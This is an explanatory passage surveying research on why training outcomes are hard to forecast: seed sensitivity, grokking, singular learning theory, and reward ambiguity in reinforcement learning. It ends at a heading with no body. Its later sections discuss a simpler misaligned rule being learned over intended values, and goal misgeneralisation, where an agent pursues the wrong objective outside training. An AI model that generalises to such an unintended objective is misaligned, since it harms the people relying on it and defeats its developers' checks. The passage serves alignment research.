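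Among the solutions, the penalty is lowest at (w1, w2) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a given w1, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to |w1|^(2/3), and the same holds for w2, so the total penalty at w1 = w2 = ½ is 26 per cent higher than at either of those points. Training ends near one of the two, and the model copies either the first number or the second. Both models give the same answers in training, but for the input (1, 0), the model that copies the first number outputs about 0.99 and the other outputs 0.

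Suppose a, b and c start at 0.501, d, e and f start at 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. The run soon fits the data with w1 and w2 almost equal, which puts it on the ridge between the valleys. There the gap between a and d grows by about 0.1 per cent per step, and after about 10,000 steps the model copies the first number. If we swap the starting values, it copies the second. Making the initial gap a thousand times smaller only delays the outcome by about 7,000 steps.

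### The butterfly effect in real networks

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how real networks respond to such small differences. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it and changed the copy's weights slightly. They then trained both networks to the end on the same batches in the same order, so any difference between the final networks came from that one change. Their main experiments used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

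At the very start of training, a change of 0.01 per cent of the scale of the starting weights, or a change to a single weight, was enough to send the two networks to different valleys. The same changes had a much smaller effect 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10 per cent still had a measurable effect.

The team used four measures of divergence. The simplest is the distance between the two lists of weights. A second measure, the loss barrier, is the largest value of

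f(α·w + (1−α)·w′) − α·f(w) − (1−α)·f(w′)

for α between 0 and 1, where w and w′ are the two lists of weights and f is the training loss without any penalty. It measures how far the loss rises on the straight line between the networks. In the model with six weights, the barrier between the two solutions is about 0.28.

A barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently, because there can be a barrier even between networks that have the same units in a different order. The third measure is therefore the barrier that remains after an algorithm reorders one network's units to match the other's. In the ResNet experiments, reordering did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that a better matching algorithm might lower them, but consider this unlikely. The fourth measure compares the activations inside the two networks on the same images. The activations differed more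 when the barrier was higher, which also suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

In the model with six weights, the gap grows exponentially while the run is on the ridge. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and they don't know what mechanism sets the actual rate. Using larger batches, a slower initial increase in the step size, or a wider and shallower network reduced the sensitivity. Combining the slower increase with the wider network helped further but did not eliminate the barriers. Kwok and colleagues also list hardware as a source of random variation, so fixing the seed alone may not make a run repeatable.

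Networks that start from pretrained weights are far less sensitive, but more pretraining does not always reduce sensitivity further. The team fine-tuned versions of BERT pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. The team saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. They speculate that long pretraining can fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle.

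### One hundred copies of BERT

Researchers already knew that fine-tuned language models could follow different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random weights of the new output layer and the random batches. Every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on familiar kinds of pairs.

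The models differed much more on pairs that swap subject and object, where accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. "The judge thanked the baker" does not imply "the baker thanked the judge", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the models varied because the loss has many local minima that a neural network is equally likely to reach.

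Later work supports a link between the valley a model ends up in and the rule it learns. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 models by whether low-loss paths connected them. The two resulting groups were essentially the models that used syntax and the models that relied on shared words.

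### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers from scratch to accept or reject sequences of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a sequence is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. Half of the training sequences, such as `(())`, satisfy both rules, and the other half, such as `((()`, satisfy neither. The rules disagree on sequences like `)(`, which did not occur in training.

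The team trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, including none. For each combination, they used five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the kind it was trained on.

On 1,000 sequences where the rules disagree, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly. Of these, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. Only three models followed the nesting rule perfectly, but 28 followed it on at least 90 per cent of the sequences, and all 28 had two or three layers. Weight decay favoured counting in models with one or three layers but nesting in models with two, so it doesn't simply select whichever rule is simpler in some general sense. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

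Starting weights and data order, both set by chance, also mattered and had similar influence. In the most extreme case, changing only one of them changed accuracy on the new sequences by more than 90 percentage points.

Eighteen of the 30 one-layer models without weight decay followed neither rule on the new sequences and instead accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket. This shortcut gives the wrong answer on many of the training sequences, and the models did not use it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Because the shortcut does not fit the training data, a forecaster who had listed every rule that does would have missed it.

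### Predicting the rule from inside the model

Li and colleagues also tried to predict a model's rule from its attention patterns on familiar sequences. They looked for heads whose attention at the end of a sequence separates the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from the rest. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new sequences. However, 32 per cent of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule had no such head, so the test missed them.

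In a stricter test, the team predicted the rules of models they had not used to fit the predictor. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, so guessing scores 0.5. Predictions based on the attention heads scored 0.85, but predictions based only on the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay scored 0.95, without examining the model's internals. When the team tested a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the fitting data, predictions based on the three settings scored only 0.54, while those based on the attention heads scored 0.73.

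A developer knows the settings before training and can use them to make a forecast. But the forecast requires many earlier runs with similar settings and is the same for every seed. The attention test can tell seeds apart, but Li and colleagues applied it to finished models.

The presence of an attention head can predict which rule a model follows even if the head doesn't cause the model to follow it. When the team forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with the most common type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule more often.

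### Why some runs keep switching rules

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, showed that the training data can determine which rule a model learns and whether it settles on one at all. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" A model can get this question right with either a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. But for "The dog that can swim will bark", the linear rule incorrectly gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions included no examples like this, where the two rules give different answers.

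The training data also contained statements that the model only had to repeat. In some, a clause separated the subject from its verb, as in the second example. Without such statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all the repeated statements had this form, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. A developer could therefore change how a model forms questions by changing the training examples for a different task.

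With a mixture of both kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs settled on one rule and ended with almost exactly 0 or 100 per cent accuracy on the new questions. In others, this accuracy kept rising and falling, while training loss and accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady.

Switching between the rules can leave the training loss steady, just as moving along the line of solutions does in the two-weight model. Qin and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between the two kinds of statement, one favouring the linear rule and the other the hierarchical rule. Some runs kept swinging even with a smaller step size towards the end of training.

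Training was least stable when the data had a moderate variety of sentence structures. The team trained models on statements with a clause in the middle and varied the number of structures. With fewer than five, training was stable because the models memorised the structures without learning a general rule. With about five to 20, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. A stable score is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a general rule.

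### Path dependence and checks during training

AI safety researchers use the term path dependence for how much the final model depends on the route training took, and not only on the data, architecture and loss. If path dependence is high, features that a network learns early shape what it learns later, so a check halfway through training may reveal lasting properties, and an early correction may have a lasting effect. But two companies using almost the same training recipe could get models that behave differently. If path dependence is low, almost every run ends with the same behaviour, so a forecaster can ignore the details of the route. However, later training may replace the properties observed halfway through, for example in a sudden transition.

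The ResNet experiments show both properties that this account combines, variation between runs and persistence within a run. Tiny changes early in training lead to different valleys, but after the short chaotic phase, only a large disturbance moves a network to another valley. A developer could therefore check fairly early which valley a run would end in.

In the grammar experiments, runs with different seeds learned different rules, but the differences did not show early in training. On the original training data, every run went through a stage, just after the training loss had levelled off, in which it followed the linear rule on all the new questions. Some runs later moved towards the hierarchical rule, so a check during the linear stage would have given the same result for every seed and been wrong about many of the final models. In the bracket task, too, models that settled on nesting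 often did so long after they had mastered the familiar sequences.

A developer can't infer from variation between seeds that a mid-training check will still be valid later in training. Repeating the check at several later points would help, provided it uses inputs for which the candidate rules give different outputs.

### Do language models agree after pretraining?

The bracket and grammar tasks are designed to leave the choice between rules open, whereas pretraining data for language models cover a much wider range of cases. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Within each size, average accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, except for two runs among the largest models, both of which had spikes in the loss.

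The models agreed less on individual answers. The team measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was about 0.7 early in training and later levelled off at about 0.5. At that level, two models that would agree on 25 per cent of the questions by chance agree on about 62 per cent. The team suspects that agreement was higher early on only because all the models gave the same wrong answers.

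In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models from the same collection trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they became less alike as they started to use context, even though every model was getting better at predicting the text. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. By the end of training, the models' predictions agreed well for common tokens but were further apart for rare tokens than they had been before training.

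These results suggest that path dependence is low for average performance and for predictions that the data constrain well, and higher elsewhere. They don't show whether large language models trained from different seeds would learn the same rule when the data fit more than one, and even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict which of the 410-million-weight runs would do badly. They summarised each run by how long its weights spent in each of five statistical states. A regression on these summaries reproduced the final scores of the ten runs almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but ten runs with two extreme cases are easy to fit. The outliers entered an unusual sequence of states long before their scores dropped. Even so, a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much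 computation.

### Chance, hardness and missing knowledge

Sensitivity to chance is one of three separate obstacles to a forecast. The model with six weights doesn't have the other two, because we know exactly how training works and the calculation is easy. We still can't predict which number a run will copy unless we know the starting values precisely.

Computational hardness is another obstacle, because a forecaster with all the relevant information may still need too long to work out the answer. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) studied the problem of finding any point where gradient descent would stop, given formulas for a smooth function and its gradient on a bounded region. Such a point always exists, and it is easy to check whether a proposed point qualifies. They proved that finding one is complete for a class of problems called PPAD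 ∩ PLS, which means that the problem is in the class and that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

PLS contains problems that one can solve by making small improvements until none is left. This process must end because there are finitely many options, but it may take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains problems that one can solve by following a one-way path from a known start to its end, in a finite network where paths never branch or merge. The path must have an end, but it may be exponentially long. Computer scientists have no fast method for solving every problem that belongs to both classes, written PPAD ∩ PLS, and generally believe that none exists.

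This theorem matters less for real training than it might seem, because the problem is hard only if the answer must be exponentially precise. At ordinary precision, gradient descent finds a stopping point in reasonable time. The theorem is also about the hardest functions anyone could construct, and about finding any stopping point rather than the one a particular run reaches.

In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018) showed that predicting whether a given weight ever becomes positive during a particular training run can be PSPACE-hard. Experts believe PSPACE-hard problems are much harder than NP-complete ones. The proof uses training examples that act like logic gates, with weights of +1 and −1 standing for true and false. Repeating suitably chosen examples in a fixed order can make gradient descent carry out any computation that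 needs only a moderate amount of memory. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, but it requires an adversary to choose the data and their order.

Even in such a construction, a rough forecast can be easy. For one type of linear classifier, Chatziafratis and colleagues note that the weights approach a single solution, although their exact movements are extremely complicated. Hardness results only rule out a shortcut that works in every case, so it is still possible to train a network for a million steps and look at the result.

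Missing knowledge is the obstacle that research can most directly reduce. No existing theory would have predicted that weight decay favours nesting in two-layer models and counting in three-layer ones. But all 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay learned the counting rule, so a forecaster who had seen similar runs could have predicted that result without knowing the seed.

### Forecasting the distribution

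Chance can make a single run unpredictable but still leave the distribution over runs predictable. If all six starting values in the earlier model vary randomly in the same way around 0.5, by symmetry half of the seeds will produce a model that copies the first number. We can calculate this without following any individual run. For real networks, developers usually have to estimate such probabilities by training repeatedly with different seeds. If 30 of 50 runs learn a rule, the estimated probability that the next run will learn it is 60 per cent, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

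The spread between runs can be small or large. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for BERT-base and the larger BERT-large on the same task. The test error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Some of this variation comes from the limited number of test examples, since two equally good models will get different examples right. Without this effect, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points. A forecaster could therefore predict BERT-base's overall error rate closely for almost any seed, but not BERT-large's.

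For the largest models, developers can't afford dozens of runs, so they would have to estimate the distribution from smaller models or different settings. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In the bracket experiments, the training settings were almost no help in predicting results for combinations that the forecaster had not seen. Rare outcomes are difficult to estimate even when developers can do dozens of runs. If none of 50 runs learns a harmful rule, the probability that the next one does could still be as high as 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

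## Sudden changes during training and whether they can be foreseen

A developer who wants to correct a model before training ends has to predict from a half-trained network what the finished one will do. The prediction can be wrong even when every measurement is accurate, because networks often behave nearly the same way for a long time and then change quickly. The later solution may replace the earlier one instead of refining it. For example, the grammar models in the previous section all followed the linear rule for a while, and some later dropped it.

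### Late generalisation on modular addition

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported an extreme case, now known as grokking. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which results wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 50 + 60 is 13 modulo 97. There are 9,409 sums of two numbers modulo 97, and a typical experiment uses half for training and the rest for testing. Within hundreds of steps, the network answers every training sum correctly but does badly on the test sums. Thousands of steps later, its test accuracy abruptly rises to nearly 100 per cent.

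Anyone who tested such a network at step 1,000 would have correctly found that it had memorised its training sums, but might have wrongly predicted that it would never improve on the other sums. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, points out that training loss and accuracy don't help with this prediction, because a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok or may never generalise.

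Some internal measures change before test accuracy does. The general solution represents numbers by waves of certain frequencies, much as a clock represents hours by angles, so adding a number becomes a rotation. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) cites work by Sivasankar that measured how well these waves are synchronised across the network. This measure reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before test accuracy rose, with an average of about 1,700. The network had therefore already changed internally when its accuracy jumped.

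Other measures change after test accuracy jumps. Truong studied the effective rank of the network's table of number representations, which is roughly how many independent directions the table uses. In one pair of networks, the ranks were about 46 and 48 at grokking, when test accuracy rose. After much longer training, the first was still about 42, but the second had fallen to about 12. A forecaster comparing the two at grokking would have expected them to stay alike. The drop in rank typically came more than 10,000 steps after the jump in accuracy, and its timing depended on the architecture. In one transformer, 87 per cent of the drop was complete at grokking, but adding a single normalisation step reduced this to 25 per cent.

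Even the general solution may not last. Truong also cites experiments in which Prakash and Martin trained networks far past grokking and found that test accuracy can fall back to chance while training accuracy stays perfect.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reported that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. But a steady score can hide an ongoing change from a forecaster even without the long delay seen in grokking.

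### Accuracy against complexity

The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives one account of why a learner might suddenly switch solutions. It describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of following a single one. The probabilities start from a prior φ(w), and each example multiplies them by the probability that the network with weights w gives to the correct answer. If L(w) is the average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, then after n examples

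probability of w ∝ φ(w)·exp(−n·L(w))

The total probability of a solution also depends on how many nearby weights do almost as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the range of w that keeps the loss within ε is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. For loss w⁴, the range is proportional to ε^¼, so λ is ¼. A low λ means the weights can vary a lot without raising the loss much, and in this theory such solutions are considered simple.

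After n examples, weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n have almost no probability. The solution's total is therefore about exp(−n·L)·(1/n)^λ, and the most probable solution is the one that minimises

n·L + λ·log n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but its λ is lower by 5. Its first term is then larger by 0.01·n, and its second is smaller by 5·log n. At n = 1,000, these differences are 10 and 34.5, so the simple solution is e^24.5, or about 40 billion, times more probable. At n = 10,000, they are 100 and 46, so the complex solution is more probable by an even larger factor. The two solutions are equally probable when n/log n = 5/0.01 = 500, which gives n of about 4,200.

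The switch is sudden because the odds depend exponentially on these differences. Between about 3,900 and 4,430 examples, the odds go from ten to one for the simple solution to ten to one against it. Nothing unusual happens to the data in that range, and both solutions existed all along.

A forecaster could use this formula to predict when a change will happen, but only with good estimates of L and λ for a solution the learner has not yet reached. If the difference in loss were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the switch would come at about 9,100 examples instead of about 4,200. The formula also leaves out the prior's constant contribution. If this made the simple solution another 150 times more probable, the switch would move from about 4,200 examples to about 4,700.

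The theory can also fail to distinguish solutions that behave differently. In the two-weight model from the earlier sections, only the combination w1 + 2·w2 affects the loss, so λ is ½ at every point on the line of zero-loss solutions. All of them have the same n·L + λ·log n, so the formula does not help predict the output for the input (1, 0).

### From Bayesian learning to SGD

SGD follows one path through the weights and may never come near the most probable solution. In grokking, for example, the memorising and the general solution both fit the training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats them as competing regions and calculates the learning coefficient λ for each in small networks with quadratic units. With 4,704 training sums and a λ lower by 5, the general solution would be about 4,704^5, or 2·10^18, times more probable. But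 the formula doesn't include the number of training steps, so it can't explain why SGD memorises first or predict whether it will take another 2,000 steps or 200,000 to reach the general solution.

The case for applying the theory to SGD rests mainly on experiments. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that must represent many features in two dimensions. At some of its stationary points, the features are arranged as the corners of regular polygons. These polygons governed both the Bayesian transitions and the stages of SGD, and in both cases learning went from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity.

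Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a similar result by Carroll and others for transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one, which is the reverse of the order in grokking. A developer who tested these models halfway through training would have seen good generalisation and had no reason to expect that further training would remove it.

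Small theoretical examples show where SGD and Bayesian learning differ. Suppose a model outputs w·x, the correct weight is zero and the training labels contain random errors. At w = 0, the gradient on each example is plus or minus the label error times x, so SGD keeps moving. If the model outputs w²·x instead, the gradient has an extra factor of 2w, so it is zero at w = 0 and SGD stays there if it arrives. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, an online post, shows that in a broader class of simple models the gradient noise disappears along flat directions like this one.

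The post tests the consequences on a two-weight loss with a valley of solutions that leads to a point of lower λ. As n grows, Bayesian probability concentrates at that point. When the loss curved upwards normally in one direction across the valley, SGD also went to the point, because noise kept pushing it onto slopes that led there. When the valley was flatter than that in every direction, SGD stopped wherever it first reached the valley, although no barrier blocked it. A forecast based on λ would have been right only in the first case, because in the second the outcome depended on the starting weights.

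In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are hard to reach. They conclude that, for reasonable training settings, the long-run distribution of SGD near a solution, if it exists, is the Bayesian distribution corrected to account for these obstacles. This result applies to late training near one solution, but forecasting sudden changes requires knowing when a run will leave one solution for another.

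### An agent that changes its strategy

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from reward. It replaces the loss with the regret G, the difference between the best achievable expected reward and the agent's own. Each setting of the weights w gets a probability proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·G(w)), where G is estimated from n recorded episodes. The estimate also uses episodes from earlier versions of the agent, corrected for how likely the weights w would be to produce them.

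Their theorem states that the total probability around a low point of the regret again depends on n·G + λ·log n, up to smaller terms. It assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting state. This holds, for example, if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal strategy. Low points that aren't optimal must also satisfy a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which must be checked case by case. This limitation matters because the theory is supposed to explain why agents spend time on strategies that aren't optimal.

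The experiments use a mouse that searches for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid and earns more for arriving sooner. In the main run, 60 per cent of the episodes placed the cheese at random and the others put it in the top-left corner. The mouse went through three phases:

- It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
- It headed for the top-left corner but passed through the cheese if it lay on the way.
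- It went straight to the cheese.

Regret stayed roughly level within each phase and dropped sharply between phases as the estimated λ jumped, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". Over 25 runs with different seeds, the average λ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. They had correctly predicted from the theory that regret would drop and λ would rise, but not when this would happen or which strategies would emerge.

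They estimated λ by letting the weights wander randomly near their current values and measuring the average rise in regret. They multiplied this rise by 1,000, so an estimate of 28 means regret rose by 0.028 on average. One estimate took five random walks of 6,000 steps each, and every step used the starting positions of 4,800 episodes, for a total of 144 million starting positions. The estimate can also change when behaviour doesn't. In every run, λ fell slowly during the third phase while the mouse kept the same strategy.

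If training had stopped in the second phase, the developers would have had a mouse agent that runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. With further training, the agent abandoned this habit rather than gradually improving it. Elliott and colleagues contrast this with the common view that an early agent is an unfinished version of the later one.

They also tried to calculate the time of the first switch from the training settings. With α for the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and γ for the factor by which each step of delay reduces the reward, their best fit was

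steps = −180 + 688·α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

The formula was within about 9 per cent for every run in the fit. But it contains neither λ nor the regret, and Elliott and colleagues fitted it to runs that had already finished. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99 it gives about 1,740 steps, although at those settings the mouse always skipped the second phase. They argue that a larger α gives the agent more incentive to leave the first phase, yet in the formula a larger α delays the switch to the second, so a forecaster who reasoned from incentives alone could easily have got the direction of the effect wrong.

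### Training examples that help and then hurt

If a network learns in stages, the effect of a training example may depend on when the network sees it. The influence function, the usual method for tracing behaviour back to data, estimates how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly more, and it assumes a single stable solution. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian version that can be calculated at any point in training. In this version, counting one example more heavily lowers the loss on another if the two losses have positive covariance, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together across the network's probable weights.

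During a switch, two solutions are probable at once. If the first has probability p, the covariance is the average covariance within the two solutions plus

p·(1 − p)·(difference in i's loss)·(difference in j's loss)

where each difference is between the two solutions. Suppose that the switch lowers the loss on one example by 0.4 and on another by 0.2. The extra term is 0.02 when the two solutions are equally probable, but only 0.0008 when one of them has 99 per cent of the probability. So influence can peak in the middle of a switch, and the peak is highest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. It can also change sign, because examples that help each other under one solution may conflict under the other.

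Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of plants and animals. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. Early on, giving the dog example more weight helped the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, the extra weight made its answers about the sparrow worse. Retraining without the dog example produced a similar pattern over time. When they removed an example only briefly, the damage was greatest if the removal coincided with the peak in the example's estimated influence.

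In language models, the influence of tokens with structural roles, such as delimiters, reportedly also changed suddenly at known developmental stages. A developer who decides which data to remove by studying the finished model could therefore misjudge what those data did earlier in training. But influence peaks during a switch, so a developer who sees the peak learns which examples the switch involves but has little or no time to prepare.

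### Can a simpler wrong solution win?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the trade-off between loss and λ to argue that good training data may not be enough for safety. Suppose the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that it has the lowest loss. Human values contain many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rule of thumb that ignores the rare ones might have a much lower λ. At finite n, Bayesian learning could then favour the rule of thumb, although with enough data it would favour the intended behaviour. The researchers add that methods for shrinking a trained model to fit on a phone could make this worse, because they also give up some accuracy for simplicity.

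Under this formula, which solution is preferred depends heavily on how rarely the wrong one fails. For a trillion independent examples, n/log n is about 36 billion. If the wrong solution has a loss 0.01 higher, its λ would have to be lower by more than 360 million for it to be preferred. That is impossible for a network with fewer than 720 million weights, because λ is at most half the number of weights. But if the wrong solution fails on only one example in a billion, with an added loss of 1 each time, the average loss differs by a billionth and a λ lower by 37 is enough. The argument is therefore weak for mistakes that often raise the training loss and much stronger for behaviour in situations that rarely occur in training. Nobody has measured λ for an aligned and a misaligned version of a large model, so the argument relies on a guess about how much the two values differ.

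Another objection is that SGD isn't Bayesian. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that most of the theory's results concern Bayesian learning, and they rely on experiments like Carroll's to connect it to SGD. They also respond to the objection that the whole research programme is unnecessary because practical methods have worked so far without a theory. They reply that people also developed steam engines by tinkering, until accidents at higher pressures and temperatures made a theory of heat necessary. This is a reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one. A final objection to the programme is that large networks may be too complicated to understand. They point to interpretable structure found inside language models, but concede that we may not be able to understand networks well enough to make them safe.

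### Warnings before the change

Estimates of λ have mostly described transitions that were already under way. In the mouse experiment, λ rose as the regret fell, so watching the regret would have revealed the change at the same time with far less computation. Exact forecasts are possible in some models that are simple enough to solve. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) derives formulas for the probability of grokking and the distribution of its timing in two such models.

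For ordinary networks, Xu's commutator defect comes closest to an advance warning. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network takes a training step on a random batch A and then one on a random batch B, while a second copy takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the lengths of the two steps. It is zero in the two-weight model, because each example multiplies the error by a fixed factor and the order of the factors doesn't matter. It grows when a step on one batch changes the gradient on the other in a way that depends on the order.

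Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both ten times its initial value and a fixed minimum. He took this rule from his earlier work on modular arithmetic and applied it to two new tasks, which is a fairer test than choosing a threshold after seeing the results. On a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm went off 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of them and never went off in the twelfth. It also generally preceded grokking on the other task, which was to track the nesting depth of brackets after training on only 50 sequences.

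The alarm says little about when the change will come. Three of the bracket runs used the same learning rate and different seeds:

| Alarm at step | Grokking at step |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 13,500 | 29,000 |

Runs that grok later tend to get a longer warning. For the command task, Xu fits the warning time as 0.149·t^1.18, where t is the step at which the run groks. The fit is close (R² = 0.99), but partly because the alarm usually comes so early that the warning time is nearly equal to t. A forecaster would also need to know t to use the formula, and t is the quantity to be forecast. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a warning time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

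Rising curvature can give false alarms. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, curvature also grew 30 to 50 times in runs that did not grok, so a tenfold rise alone does not show that a network is about to generalise.

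## Why the same training behaviour fits several objectives

Different objectives can call for the same actions in every situation that occurs in training and for different actions elsewhere. So even if a forecaster could predict exactly what a trained agent will do in all the training situations, they could not tell from that alone which objective it has.

### Many rewards for one policy

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning observe a policy and try to infer the reward it maximises, but they always find more than one reward that fits.

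A simple example has three rooms in a row: left, middle and right. At each step an agent can stay or move to a neighbouring room, and each step of delay halves the value of a reward (a discount factor γ of 0.5). The agent always moves right until it reaches the right room, and then stays there.

An obvious guess is that it gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the right room. Starting from the middle, moving right and staying there is then worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Starting from the left room, the same policy is worth 1 because the rewards come a step later. Going left from the middle and then coming back is worth only 0.5, so the observed policy is best.

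A reward that is always zero also fits any training behaviour, because every policy gets the same total reward under it and is therefore optimal. For the same reason, it can't help predict what the network will do, and it would score zero on the measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues.

Other rewards look quite different from the first guess but lead to the same policy. Choose any number Φ for each room, called its potential, and add to the reward for a step from room s to room s′ the amount

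γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, with later steps discounted, the additions cancel in pairs:

−Φ(s₀) + γ·Φ(s₁) − γ·Φ(s₁) + γ²·Φ(s₂) − … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting room s₀. It is the same for every policy, so it can't change which policy is best. This is potential-based shaping. With a potential of 4 for the left room and 0 for the others, the rewards become:

| Step | First guess | Shaped reward |
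|---|---|---|
| left to left | 0 | −2 |
| left to middle | 0 | −4 |
| middle to left | 0 | 2 |
| middle to middle | 0 | 0 |
| middle to right | 1 | 1 |
| right to middle | 0 | 0 |
| right to right | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, going left from the middle gives twice the reward of going right, but the agent then loses 2 for each step it stays in the left room, or 4 when it leaves. Going left and coming back is worth 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5 in total, the same as before.

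This ambiguity mostly doesn't matter for forecasting, because the two rewards favour the same policies even if someone changes which rooms connect, provided the discount factor stays the same. If the discount factor fell to 0.1, the shaped reward would favour going left and staying there.

A third kind of ambiguity is more serious. Suppose the cheese is in the right room in every training episode. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the right room" then give identical rewards at every step. Training covers three of the nine combinations of agent position and cheese position. If someone moves the cheese to the left room, an agent in the middle should go left under the first objective and right under the second.

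In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) borrow two terms from Amin and Singh for ways the same behaviour can fit several rewards. Representational unidentifiability arises when a change to the reward, such as doubling it, doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour is optimal for two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some other situation. More observations can resolve only experimental unidentifiability.

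Even a developer who knows the training reward, rather than having to infer it from behaviour, cannot tell from that reward alone which objective the agent will learn. Training adjusts the weights using only the rewards the agent actually receives, and in the cheese example those are the same for both objectives. Similarly, every solution on a line fit the training data for the model with inputs (x, 2x), so the data alone did not determine which one it learned.

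### The coin at the end of the level

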